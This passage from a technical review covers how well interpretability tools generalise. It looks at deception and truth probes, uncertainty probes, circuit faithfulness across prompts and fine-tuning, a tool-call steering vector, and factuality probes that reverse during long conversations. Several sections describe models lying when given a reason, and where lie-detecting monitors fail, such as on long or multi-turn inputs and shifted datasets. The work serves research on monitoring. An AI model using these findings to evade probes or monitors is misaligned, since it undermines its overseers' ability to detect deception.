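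The same study trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, without regard to truth. These probes also did well on the translations, where a statement's probability correlated with its truth at 0.95. They did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be less probable. High accuracy on the translations is therefore weak evidence that a probe tracks truth, because a probe for probability could achieve it too.

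*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. On held-out TruthfulQA questions, the probe beat both the model's own assessment of its answers and the probability the model gave them by nearly 20 percentage points, but it failed to generalise to eight other datasets.

More recent studies focus on lies. Most training data come from models that researchers told to lie, but the lies that matter in deployment are ones nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two kinds of lie in the 70B chat version of Llama 3.1. Every scenario gave the model a fact and then a question about it. In the instructed set, the system prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous set, the scenario only gave the model a reason to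 deceive, and another language model judged whether it had done so. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive replies.

| Probe trained on | Scored on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.93 | 0.98 |
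| Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Probes trained on spontaneous lies transferred almost perfectly. Transfer in the other direction was weaker but still useful, although the last row shows the best result from several choices of training tokens.

The difference was larger when probes had to distinguish honest replies, fabrications and omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous lies identified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. A probe trained on instructed lies identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Its average of 28% was below the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. It still recognised nearly all honest replies, so overall accuracy would have understated the failure.

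Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies are better training data because they leave subtler traces, or that the judge's noisier labels made the probe less likely to rely on features of one setting. A probe trained on instructed lies might also detect the instruction rather than the lie. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version that transferred best was trained at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and it still ranked spontaneous lies fairly well.

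Steering showed the opposite asymmetry, with directions from instructed lies generally better at making the model lie or stop lying in the other setting. The most effective directions came from the end of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous lies was right only 53% of the time. A direction that is good at steering may therefore be poor at detecting lies, and vice versa. The study covers one model and artificial scenarios, so the asymmetry may not hold elsewhere.

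### Probes that rank lies below honest answers

Al Zami and colleagues tested probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies written by four open models. For Llama-3.3-70B, they used five Liars' Bench datasets and a sixth dataset of statements that the model made under honest and deceptive instructions. They trained a probe on each of the six and tested it on the other five. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the training dataset and 0.732 on the others. In six of the 30 transfer tests, the probe did worse than chance.

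The AUROC of 0.12 mentioned earlier comes from a dataset in this benchmark where the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. That probe read layer 20. A probe trained the same way at layer 40 had an AUROC of 0.936, so the inverted ranking depended on the layer. But with a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies.

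Even the AUROC of 0.936 is less impressive than it looks, because random directions in the activation space often separated the same data. The central 95% of their AUROCs extended up to 0.926. Random directions did this well because 125 of the 139 lies denied knowledge, compared with only 135 of 2,000 honest answers. A rule that checked only whether a reply denied knowledge had an AUROC of 0.916.

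To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.779, while the range for random directions reached 0.733. The lies and honest denials were replies to different questions, so the topic could explain part of the remaining signal.

According to their review of earlier work, deception probes have also learned to detect negation, text probability, writing style, and scenarios that merely involve deception. Any of these cues can reverse between datasets, as the cue in the earlier example did.

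A probe trained on all the datasets except the one it was tested on had an average AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.732 for a probe trained on one dataset. Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction without labelled lies, by having the model play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activations. It reached 0.916 on Llama but only 0.453 on Qwen2.5-72B, where single-dataset probes reached 0.559. Without the dataset of denials, the pooled probe matched this direction on Llama, so most of the direction's apparent advantage came from that dataset, in which wording predicts the label.

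Even without such remedies, the layer-40 probe, trained only on instructed pairs, had an AUROC of 0.971 on Llama's own lies from a separate collection with different system prompts, but it inverted on lies about insider trading. One successful test on new data is therefore not enough to show that a deception probe works generally. Tests on tool-using agents, discussed later, give further reason for caution.

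### Training on text the model did not write

Many training sets consist of off-policy text because real examples of rare behaviours are hard to collect. Al Zami and colleagues cite *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch, Dower and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that probes perform worse when trained on such text. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) adds that how the text is produced mattered much more for some behaviours than others, and most for those defined by the intent behind a response rather than its surface form.

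This pattern is plausible because a list is visible in the text, whoever wrote it, but whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model that produced it believed. A model reading another author's false statement need not be in the same internal state as one that is lying.

Al Zami and colleagues' results are consistent with an advantage for on-policy data. Replacing the instructed pairs with 3,285 of Llama's own replies, labelled according to what the model believed, raised the average AUROC on the five benchmark datasets by 0.100. But the new data also had different prompts and labels, so the use of Llama's own replies may not be the only reason for the gain.

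Checkervarty investigated how much text written by other models is needed to train a probe. The probes were trained on the 27B chat version of Gemma 3 to detect three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four other language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty scored the probes on 14 evaluation sets, each covering one kind of conversation, such as medical dialogues or replies that ignore a newly supplied document. Most of the evaluation sets for harmful replies and instruction following included a good and a bad reply to each user message, so a probe that only recognised the topic would score at chance.

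The refit control gave an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three properties, so the activations contained the needed information and any shortfall was due to the training data. In the table, transfer is the median AUROC of probes trained on one kind of conversation and scored on the others. The last column compares how much training improves a probe when the training data include the tested kind of conversation and when they don't.

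| Property | Transfer, synthetic text | Transfer, real text | Share of improvement without the tested kind (synthetic / real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 | 95% / 95% |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 | 90% / 76% |
| Reply follows instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 | about 67% / 51% |

Within a single kind of conversation, no property was much harder to learn than the others. With synthetic text, 7 to 11 examples of the right kind typically gave half the possible improvement. The properties differed in how well learning from one kind of conversation carried over to other kinds. For example, a probe that has learned to recognise an unjustified refusal may not recognise a reply that contradicts a document, although both fail to follow the instruction.

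Checkervarty uses this to estimate how much more mixed data a probe needs than data of exactly the right kind. With $K$ kinds of conversation and a transfer AUROC of $T$, the multiplier is approximately

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

If the kinds transfer perfectly, $T$ is 1 and no extra data is needed. If transfer is at chance, $T$ is 0.5 and the probe needs $K$ times as much data. For real instruction-following data, $K = 6$ and $T = 0.59$ give a multiplier of 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The formula was within a factor of two on 12 of the 14 evaluation sets with real data, but on only 8 of 13 with synthetic data. It is useful for planning how much data to collect but not for predicting accuracy.

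Adding training examples can make a probe less accurate. With a prompt that described instruction following but not the kinds of conversation in the evaluation, synthetic data from Llama-3.3-70B gave an average AUROC of 0.778 at 80 examples and 0.712 at 590. Describing those kinds in the prompt raised the average AUROC at 590 examples to 0.879. Even synthetic data written for exactly the right kind of conversation levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96, while real examples reached 0.99 or more, so the synthetic conversations evidently lacked something that adding more of them could not provide.

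### Uncertainty probes on short and long answers

A probe can also estimate whether a model's answer is likely to be wrong. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 such probes under increasingly large changes in data. They measured how well each probe ranked answers by reliability. The evaluator discards the most uncertain answers step by step and plots the average quality of the rest. The prediction–rejection ratio compares the area under this curve with the areas for random and perfect rankings:

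$$PRR = \frac{A_{probe} - A_{random}}{A_{perfect} - A_{random}}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0. The table gives results for a small neural-network probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with quality measured by an automatic check of factual consistency.

| Probe's training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, from the same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
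| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| None: the probability the model gave its answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe beat the model's own probability only when it was trained on data from the dataset it was tested on. Without such data, the model's own probability would be the better choice. On long answers, neither method worked when the dataset changed, and the probe stayed near chance even when trained on several related datasets.

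Linear probes still performed well when each was trained and tested on a single dataset. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the activations still contain information about correctness, but that the relationship between activations and correctness changes from one dataset to another.

The collapse on long answers depends partly on the definition of a correct answer. When a language model judged quality instead, the probe scored 0.33 on its own dataset and 0.08 to 0.14 elsewhere, so it kept about a quarter to two fifths of its performance. The tests also don't isolate the effect of length, because the long answers were mostly summaries and the short ones were answers to factual questions.

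Some design choices mattered far more on new datasets than on the training dataset. When probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, a last-layer probe scored 0.52 and a middle-layer probe 0.58, averaged over Llama and Gemma 2 9B. When they were trained on a different task, the scores were −0.05 and 0.25. Probes also transferred better when they used activations averaged over the whole answer instead of only those at its last token. A developer who compared these options on held-out examples from the training dataset would have little reason to prefer either.

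*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly. The probes transferred reasonably well between datasets in the same field, especially mathematics, but not consistently between factual questions and mathematics. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), linear probes that predicted a writer's language proficiency lost accuracy after about layer 25 of Qwen3-4B, and they lost much more on texts from collections they were not trained on.

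### What the successful probes had in common

The clearest success under controlled changes is a probe for binding errors. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models lists that paired names with tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one name. A linear probe on the model's activations often predicted the correct task even when the model answered incorrectly, so disagreement between the probe and the answer indicated a likely error.

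The probe was trained once on each of six models, then kept fixed while the test data varied. The table shows how much the probe's AUROC for detecting errors exceeded that of the model's own confidence.

| Change in the test data | Average advantage over six models | Models with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 6 |
| New names and tasks | 0.110 | 6 |
| New distracting prose | 0.104 | 6 |
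| New amount of interference | 0.086 | 6 |
| New names, tasks and prose | 0.074 | 5 |
| New amount of interference and new prose | 0.073 | 5 |

The probe's advantage over the baseline persisted under each change made alone and shrank when two were combined. The exception in both combined tests was OLMoE-1B-7B, where the probe had little advantage to begin with. Because the baseline may also get worse under a shift, these differences don't prove that the probe's own AUROC stayed constant. On the original data, the entropy of the model's predictions, another simple measure of its uncertainty, did nearly as well as the probe. The task is also artificial, with single-token answers.

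The design of this training data probably helped, because Ravulapalli and colleagues paired names and tasks at random in every example, so a name alone gave no information about the answer. When they kept the list fixed and changed only the name in the question, the probe's prediction usually changed to match the new name. By contrast, the datasets with telltale punctuation or denials let a probe do well without detecting the intended property. Refitting the probe on data with the same flaw would not reveal the problem.

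The changes also left the task intact. The model still had to look up a pairing when the names and prose were new, and still had to find an answer in a passage when the SQuAD prompts were reworded. Probes did worse when one label covered several problems. For example, a missing passage and an invented celebrity both make a question unanswerable, but a model may detect them differently. Checkervarty's results support this explanation most directly, because the probes and generation method were the same for all three properties and only the best-covered property transferred almost completely.

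Similarity between directions was not enough to predict these differences. In Checkervarty's study, the average directions for different kinds of conversation were about equally close to perpendicular for all three properties, even though the properties differed greatly in how well they transferred. Developers therefore need to test a probe on whole kinds of conversation held out of its training data, rather than on random held-out examples from a mixture. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes perform poorly on long and multi-turn inputs, so the kinds held out for misuse monitors should include both.

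## Circuits found on template prompts and tested on other prompts

Probes often fail on new datasets, but according to the earlier argument from mechanisms, a correctly identified circuit should hold on any text. Researchers have tested this by finding a circuit on one kind of prompt and scoring it on others.

### A circuit for choosing a name

The most studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

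The measure of success was the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the other name's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small's average difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

Each sentence also had a contrasting version with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no single right answer. Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the output of one attention head (one of the 12 parallel units in each attention layer) with its output on the contrasting sentence. The replacement applied only along a direct route from that head to a chosen target. They judged that a head mattered if the logit difference fell sharply. They started with the heads that directly affect the output,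 then worked back to the input by finding the heads that influence those.

The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues interpreted it as an algorithm with three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

The circuit was scored by replacing the activations of every head outside it with averages over contrasting sentences from the same template. The average logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of the full model's value.

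Other tests were less favourable. When they disabled all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They added the backups to the circuit but still found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently, by up to 3.09. A simpler circuit without the backups came even closer to the model's average, with a gap of 0.1, but was easier to prove incomplete. A circuit can therefore score well on faithfulness without including everything the model uses.

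### Prompts that should defeat the algorithm

The three-step algorithm gives no answer if both names appear twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) created such prompts by inserting "Mary was happy" between the two clauses. In a second variant, they added another sentence about Mary, so the right answer appeared three times and the wrong one twice. They scored the unchanged circuit on 200 prompts of each kind, then searched for a new circuit on each variant.

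| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit | Faithfulness, original circuit | Faithfulness, new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong name repeated | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | – |
| Both names appear twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 0.765 |
| Right name appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.778 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so 1 is ideal. The model did worse on the variants but still usually got them right, while the circuit did much better on them than the model it was meant to explain.

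Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. In the original sentences John is the only repeated name, so the circuit includes a path into the repetition-detecting heads from the second "John" but not from any "Mary". On the new prompts the full model detects the repetition of both names. But the test cuts every path outside the circuit, so the heads detected only the repetition of "John", which led the circuit to the right answer.

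The new circuits used the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus 10 connections for each extra "Mary". Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The components do generalise, but the three-step algorithm does not describe what the model does on these prompts. With two repeated names, the model has to choose which to suppress, and it did better when the right name came first. The score did not carry over either, because predicting the model's logit difference from the original circuit would have overestimated it by a factor of 2.6 on the hardest variant. "The circuit transfers" can mean that the model uses the same components, that it follows the same algorithm, or that the circuit gets a similar score, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

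### What the faithfulness score depends on

Even on the original sentences, the circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored the name circuit with other reasonable methods. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Scores fell when they replaced activations at every token rather than sparing the positions the circuit specifies, and some combinations of methods gave scores below zero. Scores also depended on the order of the names in the sentence and the number of contrasting sentences used for the averages.

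The order of averaging also changed the circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's average. But the circuit recovers 75% on the first prompt and 300% on the second, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before computing the percentage. Averaging the percentages for each prompt instead gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

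On single prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extremes are largely harmless because they arise when the model's own effect, the denominator of the score, is small. In the example above, the circuit is off by 1 on both prompts. The small denominator explains the extreme percentages, but an error of 1 matters most where the model is nearly undecided, since it can change the predicted answer.

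The choice of replacement values also determines what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers compiled from short programs, where the correct circuit is known. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing its activation with zeros destroyed that information, so the connection counted as part of the circuit. It did not count when the replacement came from another prompt, because that changed nothing.

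The same holds for the name circuit. Averages over contrasting sentences still contain the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit explains only which name the model chooses once it is going to output one. In a conversation, the model must also determine whether to output a name at all, which the circuit does not explain.

Changing the contrasting prompts can change the circuit almost completely. *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept the target prompts for a toxicity task in Gemma 2 2B and replaced only the contrasting prompts with web text. The new circuit's overlap with the original (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.07. Steering vectors built from the two circuits were still fairly similar (cosine of at least 0.60) and had similar effects on the model. On a multiple-choice test of sycophancy, the method failed completely when web text replaced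 the matching multiple-choice prompts.

### Whether one task has one circuit

A faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms, and its faithfulness score does not reveal this. Researchers nevertheless often infer that a circuit that is faithful on template prompts is how the model does the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this inference by deliberately mixing two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on recalling which object is in which box, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the separate circuits (0.92 and 0.60). About 70% of its connections came from only one of the two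 separate circuits.

They then varied the syntax, difficulty or subject matter of individual tasks. For each pair of variants, they checked whether the circuit found on one variant was about as faithful on the second as the circuit found on the second itself. The table combines results from GPT-2 small and two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
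|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling what is in a box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways, but complete failure was also rare. One-way transfer may mean that one variant requires everything the other does, plus something more. Changing only the answer's position could make a large difference. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Such a drop within short lists is a poor sign for circuits applied to long documents, although it doesn't show how large the drop would be there.

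Wu and colleagues go further and argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because a task can be worded in countless ways. They computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject. The circuits fell into two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

However, low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search for a circuit is noisy. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that the circuit computed from a question sometimes failed to reproduce the model's answer to it, while a circuit computed from a paraphrase succeeded. The paper attributes this to importance scores that are too coarse to pick out exactly the right connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that function stayed nearly unchanged across different samples of its data,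 with transfer ratios of 0.990 to 1.017, but that test covered one model family and varied only how common the tokens were. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred one way (0.55). Scoring a circuit on the new prompts is therefore more informative than comparing lists of connections.

A circuit found in one format can still help predict behaviour in another. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) located circuits on problems written in numerals and measured how much models used them on the same problems written in words. Models that did not use the numeral circuit almost always failed the worded problem, but using it did not guarantee success. This measure predicted success at least as well as probes trained on thousands of examples. It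 does not assume that the circuit is the whole explanation, and to use it a developer would need only a format in which the model already does well.

### Circuits after fine-tuning

Chat training changes the weights, so a circuit found in a base model may no longer apply. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) identified a circuit of 72 attention heads in LLaMA-7B for the box task, with seven boxes per prompt. They then measured the faithfulness of the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. They defined faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's, so their values are not comparable with faithfulness values based on logit differences.

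| Model | Further training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, base model's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored almost zero. The algorithm was also the same in all the models, with groups of heads passing along the position of the correct box in the list. Copying activations from the fine-tuned models' circuits into LLaMA improved its answers, so fine-tuning had strengthened the existing mechanism. It had also added heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the two arithmetic models directly, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72.

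Fine-tuning may change the connections between components more than the components themselves. A head can stay in a circuit while the heads it draws on change. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compared the most important 5% of connections before and after fine-tuning. Most of the connections that entered or left this set were in the middle layers, while the early layers changed very little.

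The Vicuna result is the most relevant to deployment. The circuit still worked on the original box sentences after chat training changed the model's weights, which is encouraging for a skill that the training left almost unchanged. The result does not show that Vicuna uses the circuit when a user mentions a box in the middle of a conversation, and it is weak evidence about behaviours that chat training creates, such as refusal.

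### Chats, long prompts and attribution graphs

Most successful explanations in interpretability come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), a case study of web agents. One obstacle is writing a contrasting prompt, because a name is easy to swap but a general instruction has no clear matching opposite. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, supports circuit discovery on 15 built-in tasks but offers its instruction-following task only for evaluation, because that task has no natural contrasting pair. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) proposes a partial solution for behaviours that fine-tuning introduces, such as refusing or following a chat template. The method removes the part of the prompt that triggers the behaviour and checks whether the behaviour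 still appears in the generated text.

An attribution graph explains the model's computation on a single prompt, so it doesn't require a template. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the method, researchers first replace the model's MLP layers with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activation. The graph then links the prompt's tokens, the active transcoder features and the candidate next tokens, and each link is weighted by its contribution. Researchers have to test other prompts to learn whether the explanation also holds for them.

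Researchers have applied the method to chat models, mostly on short inputs. *ADAG* (2026) automatically generated descriptions of such graphs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on questions about state capitals and on cases of harmful medical advice. *CodeCircuit* (2026) used graphs from the 2B chat version of Gemma 2 to judge whether generated code was correct, and skipped every prompt longer than 550 characters (fewer than 100 English words). Each token adds features at every layer, and the number of possible links grows even faster. Finding circuits on template prompts also takes a lot of compute. The 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about 736 GPU-hours.

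*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reduces the problem by averaging features over each turn of a conversation. In a 14-turn example, a model went from refusing to producing repetitive nonsense. The attribution graph for this conversation had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million links, which automatic pruning cut to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 links. The researchers then picked out a path by hand from the repetitive output back to features for jailbreak prompts, nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. This path is a plausible explanation of the failure, but it is best treated as a hypothesis because it was chosen by hand from about 110,000 links in one conversation.

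### How a model decides to call a tool

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test on agent prompts. It studied whether a model calls a tool or answers in text. In Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, the first token of the reply determines which happens, because every tool call opens with a reserved token. Agent prompts also contain role instructions, tool descriptions and a template for the call's format, so it is hard to know what to vary. Gong and colleagues found that changing one verb was enough to change the type of response. Asking the model to "write" a function often led to a tool call, while asking it to "discuss" the same function led to text.

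The study used 500 pairs of coding prompts that differed only in the verb, keeping only pairs in which the verb changed whether the model called a tool. Copying the layer 24 activation from the last token of the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt produced a tool call every time. Averaging the difference between the two activations over 300 pairs gave a tool-call vector, which was then added to or subtracted from the activations on other prompts.

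| Test prompts | Tool calls stopped by subtracting the vector | Text replies turned into calls by adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out coding pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
| Requests with no explicit action verb | 93.1% | – |
| Multi-turn telecom support tasks | 36.7% | 70.0% |

For web search, databases and email, Gong and colleagues rescaled the vector using examples from each domain. These prompts kept the original scaffolding. The support tasks, from τ²-Bench, were much closer to deployment, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions on these tasks, so the tool-call vector clearly had an effect, but it was much less reliable than on the coding prompts. Adding it raised the call token's logit by an average of 19.42, compared with 7.39 on the coding prompts,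 but changed fewer decisions. Across seven models, the average success rate on the support tasks ranged from 48% to 85%.

Gong and colleagues also investigated what determines whether the model calls a tool. Under the coding prompt, the probability of a tool call was 0.85 for a neutral request and 0.004 for a request with an analysis verb such as "discuss". With only the format template as scaffolding, the probability was almost 1 for both kinds of request, and without the template it was almost 0. The template therefore creates a strong tendency to call tools, which analysis verbs suppress. In support of this, disabling the five transcoder features that contributed most to the suppression raised the call rate on analysis requests to 25.5%.

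This explanation is less complete than the one for names in GPT-2 small. The circuit searches found relevant components, but reproducing the decision closely required computation spread across the model. Gong and colleagues used only the filtered coding pairs to trace how the vector forms. They point out that the vector's effect on other requests shows that the model reuses the same internal state, but does not show that it reaches that state in the same way. They also did not test whether the model chose the right tool or gave it valid arguments, which matters at least as much to anyone running an agent.

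## How representations change over conversations and longer contexts

Gong and colleagues' tool-call vector was less reliable in long support conversations than on short coding prompts, but the conversations also had different tasks, tools and instructions. Researchers can isolate the effect of earlier text by adding only context and keeping the model, probe and questions fixed. Lampinen and colleagues did this with the factuality probe mentioned earlier, and it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic.

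### Following a factuality probe through a conversation

They studied the 27B chat version of Gemma 3 with yes/no questions. If most of the true answers were "yes", a probe could succeed by detecting that word. To prevent this, they had a language model write questions on each topic and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true. They then removed ambiguous questions by hand. Generic questions covered the model's identity and basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Topic questions were about the subject of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences.

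Each question appeared once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", as if the model had given that answer. The researchers recorded activations at the answer token and trained a logistic regression on those from generic questions to separate true answers from false ones. Reading activations after the answer shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given.

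They summarised the results with a margin score. Let $\phi(q, a)$ be the probe's raw score for answer $a$ to question $q$, with higher values meaning "more factual". For each question $q_i$, $a_i^+$ is the true answer and $a_i^-$ the false one:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

If the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it subtracts 3. A negative margin means that the probe gives false answers higher scores than true ones in total. The sum can hide differences between questions. For example, contributions of 6, 5, −1 and −2 give a margin of 8, although half the questions are reversed. The margin also stays the same when both answers' scores shift equally. In one conversation, all answers drifted somewhat towards "non-factual", which would cause extra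 errors in a monitor with a fixed threshold.

One experiment used a short prompt stating that it was "opposite day", with two examples of false answers. After this prompt, a truth probe trained without any preceding text ranked false answers to new science questions above true ones, and a similar probe for ethics also reversed. Both probes may have been detecting the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true or ethical one, rather than truth or ethics.

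To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and still labelled the true answers as true. A direction that tracked the expected answer would misclassify most of these examples. They also chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled generic questions in the conversations they studied, so the later failures are not due to the probe having stopped working altogether at that layer.

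### True and false answers trade places

In the main experiments, the researchers replayed two conversations as if Gemma had produced them. In one, published in earlier research, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, written by a different language model, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, in some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god.

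The margin for generic questions stayed roughly constant in both conversations, but the margin for topic questions became negative. The pattern was similar at nearly all layers where the probe could detect factuality, which began about a third of the way through the model. Gemma's own accuracy changed too:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
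|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras conversation is the clearer case, because people disagree about what a chatbot should say about its own consciousness. It also reduced accuracy on questions about the model's identity, which is unsurprising because the assistant had called itself a god. Whether a question is generic therefore depends on the conversation, so a developer cannot write one list of questions that will be unaffected in every conversation.

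The reversal is not specific to logistic regression, because Lampinen and colleagues also found it with contrast-consistent search. This method needs no labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent answers to the "yes" and "no" versions of each question. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly with no preceding text. After a conversation, the directions from these runs often scored at or below chance on topic questions, and often below chance even on generic ones, so the method was less robust than logistic regression.

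### Replayed chats, live chats and stories

Replayed text was enough to produce the reversal, although probes for lying may need on-policy training data, as discussed earlier. The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own replies. When the researchers reused the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma respond, the margin for topic questions again became negative.

The role assigned to the model mattered more. In a scripted argument, two copies of a language model took opposite sides on whether they were conscious. After a few turns, Gemma's margin moved back and forth depending on whose turn it was. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin, even though the assistant's turn contained the whole story. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations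 did. False content in the context is therefore not enough to explain the reversal.

A single exchange could partly undo the change. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message telling the model it had been under evaluation and asking it to review its answers, followed by a reply criticising those answers. The margin for chakras questions recovered substantially but did not become positive. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly shrank, although accuracy stayed at about 95%.

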